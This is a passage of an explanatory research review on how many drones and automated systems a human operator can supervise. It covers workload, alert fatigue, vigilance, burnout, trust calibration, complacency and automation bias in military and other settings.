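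In every recorded shift where one commander had more than 100 vehicles, some of the vehicles were simulated. On 16 November, for example, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones. The largest shift had 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

### Why no single ratio holds

The table starts from the invented drone above, which has a neglect time of 270 seconds, an interaction time of 30 seconds and a waiting time of 60 seconds. Its fan-out is 4. Each row changes one thing.

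| Change | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Better autonomy doubles neglect time | 540/90 + 1 | 7 |
| Bad communications halve neglect time | 135/90 + 1 | 2.5 |
| A delicate task triples interaction time | 270/150 + 1 | 2.8 |
| Demands coincide and waiting time doubles | 270/150 + 1 | 2.8 |
| A false alarm adds 30 seconds of work per cycle | 270/120 + 1 | 3.3 |
| Each order goes to a group of five drones | 4 groups × 5 | 20 |

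The last row gives by far the largest number, but that number holds only if the group can divide up the work without help. Both OFFSET commanders said that picking vehicles individually increased their workload. One called it "not only tedious, but error prone" and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. On one shift, the software kept assigning physical and simulated drones to the same job. Launching a physical drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand instead of directing groups, even though the number of vehicles hadn't changed.

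Tasks in the same mission can also need very different amounts of supervision. An OFFSET commander could order a building survey from a menu and leave the vehicles to carry it out. Getting a ground robot close enough to disable a target took much longer, because the commander sometimes had to place a waypoint within about two feet while allowing for errors in the map and the robot's reported position. A ratio of vehicles to supervisors that works for surveillance may therefore be too high when the same vehicles have to act on what they find.

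Operators can't spread out demands that arrive at the same time. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, increasing the number of replanning events from seven to 13 significantly increased both queueing and unnoticed problems, though the number of drones stayed at four. Military vehicles are especially likely to need attention at the same time. If four drones are due at one target and the target moves, all four plans become wrong at once. The fan-out formula is for vehicles that work independently, so it doesn't cover this case well.

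Unreliable machines shorten neglect time and make it harder to see which ones need help. During one OFFSET shift, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the commander kept assigning vehicles without knowing where they currently were. False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the standard fan-out measure for ignoring them.

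More experienced operators may not make up the difference. Richard and colleagues review studies of people supervising remote or multiple vehicles and find that the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of how well people take over, often better than experience. If an operator supervises so many systems that they have only 20 seconds for a problem that takes 40, training would have to halve the handling time for them to finish in time.

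### Drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is deciding how many Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), drones that will fly with crewed fighters, one person will supervise. Two designs are in production, and the service wants at least 500 of them by 2032. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that people have proposed ratios from three to eight drones per fighter, but that it is unclear how many the Air Force currently expects one person to manage.

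The proposed number of drones per pilot has risen. In March 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall announced a plan based on two drones per fighter. *ACC Boss* (Tirpak, 2023) reported that Gen. Mark Kelly, the head of Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn with one before trying more. By September 2024, Kendall said he had started with a range of three to five and was considering "bigger numbers than that", Janes reported. The following month, *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted a Lockheed Martin manager who said the company's tablet-based system would let a pilot work with four to eight drones while flying a fighter. Lockheed hopes to sell that technology, so its claim needs independent support.

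In January 2025, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said tests and simulations had shown that workable ratios of drones to pilots were "bigger than we thought" and that fairly simple autonomy had reduced pilots' workload, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*. The exact ratio is classified, and without it and the workload measurements, outsiders can't tell how many drones each pilot handled or how difficult it was.

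Public accounts of later tests don't settle how many drones one pilot can supervise. In July 2025, General Atomics ran a simulated air battle with one real drone and three virtual ones (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force F-35 fighter commands MQ-20 Avenger drone*). In a flight test that the company announced in May 2026, an F-35 teamed up with a single drone (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*). The Navy has had F-35 pilots use tablets in a simulator to control several drones against complex threats, but its announcement (NAVAIR, *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*) doesn't say how many drones each pilot had or how hard the pilots found it.

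A fighter pilot also has less time for drones than the operators in the experiments above, who had no aircraft of their own to fly. Suppose flying and fighting take up half of the pilot's time, and each drone needs 10%, as in the first example. If performance suffers when more than 70% of the pilot's time is taken up, the pilot can supervise two drones. With eight, each would get only 2.5%, or 30 seconds every 20 minutes. Capable drones might need that little on a patrol, but in an air battle several could need a decision within the same minute.

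On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, sounded more worried than Kunkel. He said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators, and that the service could "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", Trevithick reports. He wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, however complex the systems behind them.

Cropsey and Kunkel could both be right. Autonomy can raise fan-out by reducing the time a pilot spends giving orders, but each extra drone still adds sensor data for someone to interpret. Eight drones that need no orders for 20 minutes could still report the same enemy aircraft in eight slightly different places. Unless software combines those reports correctly, the pilot has to work out how many aircraft there are.

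## What happens to operators when there is too much to do, or too little?

A pilot working out whether eight drone reports describe one enemy aircraft or three has less attention for everything else. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris measured a similar effect in 1999. They asked people to watch a video of a ball game and count one team's passes while an unexpected figure, such as a person in a gorilla suit, walked among the players. Of the people who kept a single count, 64% noticed the figure, compared with 45% of those who counted bounced and aerial passes separately, although the figure was just as visible to both groups.

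Stress can narrow attention further. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, apply this research to a submarine watch, where a sailor absorbed in nearby ships may miss a genuine alert elsewhere on the display. They have no measurements of sailors, but they point out that this failure has no outward sign, because a supervisor sees only someone working hard.

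Overloaded operators also drop tasks, and may drop the most important ones. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators who planned around future busy periods missed drones that already needed help.

Interruptions also cause errors. Erik Altmann and colleagues reported an experiment in 2014 in which people worked through a fixed sequence of steps on a computer. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Errors within a step didn't increase, so people could still do the work but had lost their place. A written checklist would prevent some of these errors, but operators have no checklist for much of their work, such as working out where a truck is heading.

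The utilisation formula leaves this cost out, because it counts only the time an operator spends on each task. If $r_i$ is the time it takes to pick up the earlier work after a task of type $i$, the formula becomes

$$U = \sum_i \lambda_i (s_i + r_i)$$

The eight drones at the river crossing needed 32 one-minute checks an hour, which took up 53% of the operator's time. If the operator takes another 15 seconds after each check to find their place again, the total rises to 67%.

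### Why people stop answering alerts

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly to alerts, or not at all, after seeing many that needed no action. Much of this looks like learning that alerts rarely matter, rather than tiredness. One example comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Only 0.01% of them, or one in 10,000, related to successful attacks. Reading a single day's alerts at ten seconds each would take 219 hours.

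Better detection software might not help. Yang and colleagues found that 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, in which the software correctly matched a rule but the event had a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled security scan. The 21 practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Analysts learn these local explanations and quickly close alerts of that type, which is usually right.

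In 2013, new software at the American retailer Target detected malware that was stealing customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues speculate that the team may have been sceptical of the tool. They cite an earlier study in which security staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem, but in their own survey, 12 of 20 practitioners agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming and four disagreed.

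For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action. The table shows how many minutes the nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room.

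| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care, observed median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, observed median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily, but the observed median on the ward falls in the last row. The delays in that row were concentrated in a minority of alarms. After 80 or more alarms that needed no action, a quarter of responses took longer than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest group. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, either of which could affect both the number of alarms and the delay.

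A larger study later run by Bonafide's group covered 38 nurses and 551 hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. This time, the type of alarm predicted how fast nurses responded, but the number of recent alarms that needed no action didn't. Nurses reached patients in about a minute when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, compared with about ten minutes for other alarms, so they hadn't stopped reacting to alarms in general. Responses also slowed through the shift, from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth.

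Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, also found little sign that people become numb to alerts in general. They used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to test whether people ignore alerts because they have too much to sort through or because they have grown used to them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders about the same patient rose. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and six newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time. The records can't show whether the extra reminders overwhelmed clinicians or were simply less useful. Either way, a designer would do better to remove repeats than to keep changing how an alert looks.

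In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had one group sort simulated security alarms of which 50% were false, and another group sort alarms of which 86% were false. The second group took 40% longer and caught about the same share of real attacks. Its precision, the share of alarms it called real that actually were, was 47% lower. The higher proportion of false alarms could lower precision this much even if people's judgement stayed the same. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. The analyst's precision is 80% when half the alarms are false, but 39% when 86% are. The extra time is therefore better evidence of a burden than the fall in precision.

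Analysts can also decide correctly without knowing why their decision is right. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 analysts real alarms from their own security operations centre (SOC). The analysts' decisions were right in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Experience and confidence didn't predict who would explain correctly. The study didn't vary workload, so it doesn't show whether fatigue contributes to this gap. The gap still matters for military operators who have to report why they dismissed an alert.

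The nurses' response times don't carry over to a military watch, because the nurses were often with another patient, while a watch officer sits in front of the display. But military crews probably also sort alerts by type. Conklin and colleagues describe submarine alerts that result from how a system was installed and never clear at sea, so a crew would have good reason to ignore them. Military operators also get less correction, because an officer who dismisses a radar contact may never learn what it was, while a nurse soon finds out whether a patient was in trouble. And an enemy can exploit the sorting habit by setting off one kind of alert until the crew stops checking it.

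### When almost nothing happens

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to reproduce the problem. Participants watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain background and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. There were 12 double jumps every half hour, at irregular intervals, so fewer than one movement in a hundred was a signal. Participants missed about 16% of the signals in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and the rate rose slowly to 28% by the end of the two-hour watch. This fall in the detection of rare signals is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it happened within the first hour.

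*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Commanders should therefore rotate the people on watch instead of telling them to concentrate.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell a signal from everything else, from their criterion, or how much evidence they want before they report one. If $H$ is the share of signals they report, $F$ is the share of non-signals they wrongly report and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, sensitivity is

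$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A hypothetical observer at first reports 84% of signals and 2% of non-signals, and later reports only 72% of signals. If the observer has become more cautious but is equally sensitive, false reports should fall to 0.7%. If the observer has become less sensitive and false reports stay at 2%, sensitivity ($d'$) has fallen from 3.0 to 2.6. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that the observer has stopped paying attention for part of the time. Looking away for a seventh of the watch would also cut detections to 72%, and would cut false reports to 1.7%. The three false-report rates are so close together that an experiment needs many false reports to tell the explanations apart, and many vigilance studies record very few.

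The remedy depends on the cause. An overcautious operator needs to know that reporting a doubtful contact won't bring a reprimand. If the operator can no longer tell a periscope from a wave, a clearer display or a rest would help more.

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in a 2008 review that watching for rare signals is also stressful and hard mental work. People gave these tasks substantial workload scores on NASA-TLX, mainly for mental demand and frustration, and reported more distress and less engagement afterwards. An officer who rates a quiet watch at 14 out of 100 may therefore not have been searching very hard.

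In a 2013 study of boredom in drone supervision, Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of it, because he regularly switched back to the task. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Checking back at intervals is reasonable when the work can wait a few minutes, but it wouldn't work for a sensor operator watching for someone who steps out of a building for ten seconds.

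### Is there a best amount of work?

A popular account says that performance follows an upside-down U, poor when people have too little or too much to do and best in between. The curve goes back to a 1908 study by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, which varied the strength of electric shocks, not the amount of work. They used the shocks to train mice to choose between two boxes. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks worked better when the choice was easy.

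Later psychologists reinterpreted the curve in terms of arousal, the body's general readiness to react. Hemmerich and colleagues describe intermediate arousal as ideal for attention and link both extremes to poor performance. That may well be true, but arousal isn't the same as the number of tasks. The OFFSET commander's longest overload, for example, came from a failing network while few vehicles were active.

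Both ends of the curve have some support. Performance drops in several studies once operators are busy more than 70% of the time, and people with one input every 10 to 30 minutes get distracted. But whether giving a bored operator more to do helps, as the left side of the curve implies, depends on what is added. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the vigilance decrement. They also review research suggesting that observers' sensitivity declines more when events arrive faster, though recent work disputes this. A radar operator could therefore do worse with more blips to inspect, but better with short breaks from inspecting them.

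The curve is also hard to disprove. Unless researchers measure arousal separately, they can explain any bad result by saying the operator's arousal was too low or too high. The curve is useful as a reminder that both extremes are bad, but a commander can't use it to conclude that 50% utilisation is safe.

### Strain over weeks and months

Some effects take longer than a single shift to appear. In a survey published in 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues heard from 1,094 members of US Air Force Predator and Reaper drone crews, about half of those they asked. About 11% reported high levels of distress and 1.6% high levels of symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Respondents attributed their stress mainly to understaffing, extra duties and paperwork, rotating shifts and long hours.

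Intelligence crews reported similar problems. Prince and colleagues (2015) surveyed Air Force units that analyse footage and other intelligence, and found that 14% of 1,091 intelligence operators reported high distress, twice the rate among 447 support staff in the same units. About 2% of each group reported high levels of PTSD symptoms, so the gap in distress probably has more to do with the job's daily demands than with trauma. However, only 31% of those invited responded, and people who are struggling may be more or less likely to respond than others.

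These surveys measured distress and trauma symptoms, which differ from burnout. *Workforce mental health as health security infrastructure* defines burnout as emotional exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness from chronic stress at work. It treats moral injury, the harm from violating one's own deeply held values, as a separate problem. A drone operator could have any of these without the others, and each has a different remedy.

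Exposure to killing seems to contribute mainly to moral injury. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt, shame and burnout than crews who only do surveillance, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. The review also cites a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months, against a typical 10–18% for deployed combat troops. The review should be read with care, because elsewhere it says that drone operators' rates are comparable to those of some combat troops or even higher. Surveillance crews are also affected, since they may watch people die without being able to intervene.

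People can burn out in jobs that don't involve killing. *Organizational Risk Factors for Aircrew Health* summarises a study of 1,147 European airline pilots, 40% of whom had very high burnout by the standards of the general working population. Their burnout was related to the demands of the job and the support available. The pilots and the drone crews answered different questionnaires, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the result makes it harder to attribute all of a drone crew's exhaustion to what it sees on screen.

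The effects of workload, shifts and staffing are harder to separate. An understaffed unit works longer hours, rotates shifts more often and gives each person more to do, and a single survey can't show which of these harms operators. Changing one factor at a time, for example by adding a relief crew while keeping the missions the same, would give better evidence.

This also limits what a commander can achieve by cutting tasks. Suppose software takes over 30 of the 32 hourly checks at the river crossing. The operator then spends two minutes an hour on checks and the other 58 watching, which the utilisation formula counts as free time. If the commander concludes that the job is now easy and sends the relief operator home, the remaining operator has to watch for longer, without the breaks that restored detection in Mackworth's tests.

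## How does workload change trust and reliance?

An operator who has handed 30 of 32 hourly checks to software still has to decide how often to monitor the software. One operator may rarely look because they trust it, while another may distrust it but have no time to look. Because the same behavior can have different causes, researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting, or not acting, based on a system's output.

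### From trust to reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account, brings together research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. People's beliefs about a system shape how much they trust it, and trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it. Whether they act on that intention depends on the circumstances, including their workload. For example, an operator may trust an automatic route planner but steer the drone by hand because there is no time to set the planner up. An overloaded operator may also accept a recommendation they doubt because they don't have time to check it.

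People can also be wrong about what they would do, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to how operators will act. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated warning about an engine shut that engine down. The same pilots said in interviews that they wouldn't shut down an engine in response to such a warning. The shutdowns are an example of automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

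Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. But trust can be right on average and still be wrong most of the time, for example if an operator trusts a system equally day and night when it works well by day and badly at night. Lee and See therefore add two more properties of trust, resolution and specificity.

| Property | What it describes | Example of a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
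| Calibration | Whether trust matches the system's capability | An operator accepts every identification from software that is wrong one time in five |
| Resolution | Whether trust changes as much as capability does | The operator trusts software that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than software that is right 60% of the time |
| Functional specificity | Whether trust differs between parts of a system | The operator trusts the software to identify people because it is good at identifying vehicles |
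| Temporal specificity | Whether trust follows changes over time and in conditions | Fog comes in, but the operator trusts the software as much as on a clear day |

Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when people can't watch something directly. An operator with a heavier workload watches each system less and has to depend more on trust. The operator also has fewer chances to see a system fail and learn that the trust is misplaced.

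In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Abuse is a mistake by designers and managers, who automate whatever they can without considering the effect on people and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. A commander who sends the relief operator home because software now does most of the checks would be abusing automation in this sense.

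### Complacency and competing tasks

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the multitask version, they manually kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while the computer monitored the aircraft's systems.

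*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Four gauges showed temperature and pressure, and 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

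For some participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or nine of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups caught similar shares of the computer's misses. After 40 minutes, people with the changing system were catching more than 80% of the misses, while people with the constant system still caught only a small share. When the researchers switched off the automated monitoring for the last 20 minutes of the final session, the constant group improved but still didn't match the other group.

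Lee and See cite a related 1993 study that measured how many automation failures people caught. When reliability was constant, people whose questionnaire answers showed a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of the failures, while people with a weak tendency caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular system, but say this needs more research. Whatever the explanation, a unit can't prevent complacency by picking sceptics for the job.

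Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the system with no other task. The participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. So the failures were easy enough to see, and the complacency appeared only when people had something else to do.

Most military operators have other duties besides supervising AI. The sensor operator on a drone crew answers radio calls and chat messages while following a truck, and a pilot supervising collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) also has a fighter to fly. An officer who only has to watch an AI system during a test will probably catch more of its errors than on a real watch. A fair test would include the officer's other duties at their normal pace.

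Buyers normally want steady reliability, but here it made people worse at catching errors. A 2016 review of automation bias research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found that people made more errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A consistently good system is still usually better because it leaves fewer errors to catch, but its operators will be less prepared for the errors that remain.

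Fatigue doesn't always make people rely more on automation. Wohleber et al. had people supervise several drones in a long simulated surveillance mission, giving one group more reliable automation than another. People relied on the automation less as the mission went on, even though their accuracy on the more demanding surveillance task fell, especially with the less reliable automation. People who reported high distress also did worse when the task was demanding. A tired operator may therefore stop using a good aid or stop checking a bad one, and a commander can't assume that either error will be more common.

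### False alarms and missed events

Two monitoring systems can make the same number of errors but affect their operators differently. Joachim Meyer pointed out that operators make two separate judgements about an alerting system. They decide whether to act when it gives an alert, which Meyer calls compliance, and whether to carry on with other work while it is silent, which Meyer calls reliance (a narrower sense of the word than usual).

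A sensible operator would base the first judgement on how many alerts are real and the second on how many silences are safe:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alert}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{silence})$$

Both depend on where the designer sets the threshold. The table shows a hypothetical monitor that takes 1,000 readings, 20 of which contain a fault.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
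|---|---|---|
| Faults it catches | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 76 | 3 |
| Alerts that are real | 19 of 95 (20%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Silences that hide a fault | 1 in 905 | 8 in 985, or about 1 in 123 |

With the low threshold, an operator can safely ignore the gauges between alerts but has good reason to respond slowly when an alert sounds, because it may be a false alarm. These false alarms interrupt the operator's other work. With the high threshold, every alert deserves a quick response, but the operator has to keep glancing at the gauges throughout the watch in case the monitor has missed something, which constantly takes a little attention away from other work.

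Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens studied these effects in two experiments, reported in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching the drone's system gauges. For *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues ran a related experiment that also recorded where people looked. One group had no automated help with the gauges, another had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were only 60% reliable, one because it gave false alerts and the other because it missed faults. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

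The two judgements aren't fully independent, though. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. Misses made people less willing to depend on the aid's silence but didn't affect how they responded to alerts. False alarms made people less willing to respond to alerts and also less willing to depend on silence, even though silence from an aid that raises too many alarms is stronger evidence that nothing is wrong. One possible explanation is that people's trust has poor specificity, in Lee and See's sense. People who keep hearing false alarms may conclude that the whole system is bad and start checking gauges they could safely leave alone.

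In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than having none, so people may react less strongly to the errors of a better aid than to those of one that is wrong 40% of the time. Despite these results, false alarms are sometimes preferable to misses. An unnecessary alert about a fuel pump takes up a few seconds, whereas a missed missile launch could lead to the loss of the ship. But a designer who lowers the alert threshold to be safe should account for both the alert fatigue that follows many needless alerts and the extra checking by operators who no longer trust the aid when it is silent.

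### AI advice in ten seconds

The automation in these experiments monitored gauges, whereas Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied advice on a military identification task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

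Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

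People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often when they had AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer in 20% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

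Participants switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. But the harder rounds always came last, and some completely hid a feature that people needed for the identification, which makes taking advice more reasonable. The increase therefore isn't clear evidence that pressure makes people over-rely on AI. Many participants also couldn't do the task well. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who got every practice round wrong switched more often than people who got them all right (over 25% of the time, compared with 18%).

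The rate of switching therefore doesn't show whether people relied on the AI too much. A better measure is how often a switch led to the right answer. Among people who had done poorly in practice, only about half the switches made by those with the least AI background were to the right answer, which is what random advice would produce. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% were. People in this second group seem to have been better at telling which advice to take, not just more reluctant to take any.

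Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

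Despite this difference in reliance, the cadets and civilians trusted AI almost equally, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, but more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than people. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' reliance showed better resolution. However, the extensively tested advisers were no more accurate than the others in this experiment, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a label rather than to a difference in performance.

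Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because it may count rounds in which a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with, which isn't a rejection. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, about 44% of them (roughly 520) with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

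The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but the reason for it is unclear. The cadets were much better at the task, with an average practice score of 77% compared with 52%, but the difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for this. They also knew more about AI, but AI background didn't predict who would follow bad advice in the statistical model. Kahn and colleagues think military training may be responsible but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became widely used in between. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted volunteered to take part.

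A bigger limitation in applying the study to an operator on a busy watch is that the cadets had only one task. They were short of time, but no radio call or second display competed for their attention, and competing tasks produced the complacency in the 1993 experiments. The study also covered only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a Maven operator never looks at a vehicle because no yellow box appeared around it.

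The advice in both surveys was also a scripted line attributed to an "AI algorithm". Current AI systems can give reasons, answer follow-up questions and sound certain when they are wrong. A cadet who resists a one-line recommendation after looking at a picture for ten seconds might find a fluent paragraph harder to resist, or easier if it contains a mistake they can spot.

### When light checking is sensible

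Some researchers think psychologists call operators complacent too readily. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can say an operator checks too little without first working out how often they should check. Someone who checks a reliable system at the best possible rate will still miss some failures, because they have other things to look at. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) similarly uses the cautious term "apparent over-reliance". An operator who misses something the computer also missed may have trusted the computer too much, or may have looked carefully and found the case hard.

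A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let $p$ be the chance that the system is wrong about an item, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the loss if nobody catches it and $c$ the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose software is wrong about one item in 1,000, and a ten-second check catches 80% of its errors. The check is worth making only if an uncaught error does more harm than losing 10/(0.001 × 0.8) = 12,500 seconds of the operator's time, or about three and a half hours. An operator could reasonably skip it for a routine supply report. A strike on the wrong building would do so much harm that the check is worth making before every strike, even with software this reliable.

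Workload changes $c$ in this calculation. If other urgent tasks are waiting, ten seconds might be worth three times as much as on a quiet watch, and the error would have to waste more than ten hours to justify the check. So it can be rational for a busy operator to check less. However, a hurried check also catches fewer errors, and the operator may not have a good estimate of $p$. The calculation justifies light checking only where someone has measured how often the system is wrong.

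A missed failure is weak evidence of complacency by itself. The evidence is stronger if an operator doesn't check more when the system gets worse, or gains nothing elsewhere from the time saved by not checking. A 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues has evidence on both points. When reliability was constant, the system missed two failures every ten minutes for some people and seven for others. A sensible operator would watch the second system much more closely, yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of these failures they caught. People whose system varied in reliability caught far more and were no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the constant-reliability groups gained no measurable benefit from neglecting the gauges.

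This looks like real complacency, though the experiment had limits. With 24 participants, it may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the two constant levels or a small drop in performance on the other tasks. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on those tasks, and no one was in danger if a gauge drifted. Eye tracking can provide more direct evidence, because it shows how often people looked at the gauges before a failure, whether or not they then caught it.

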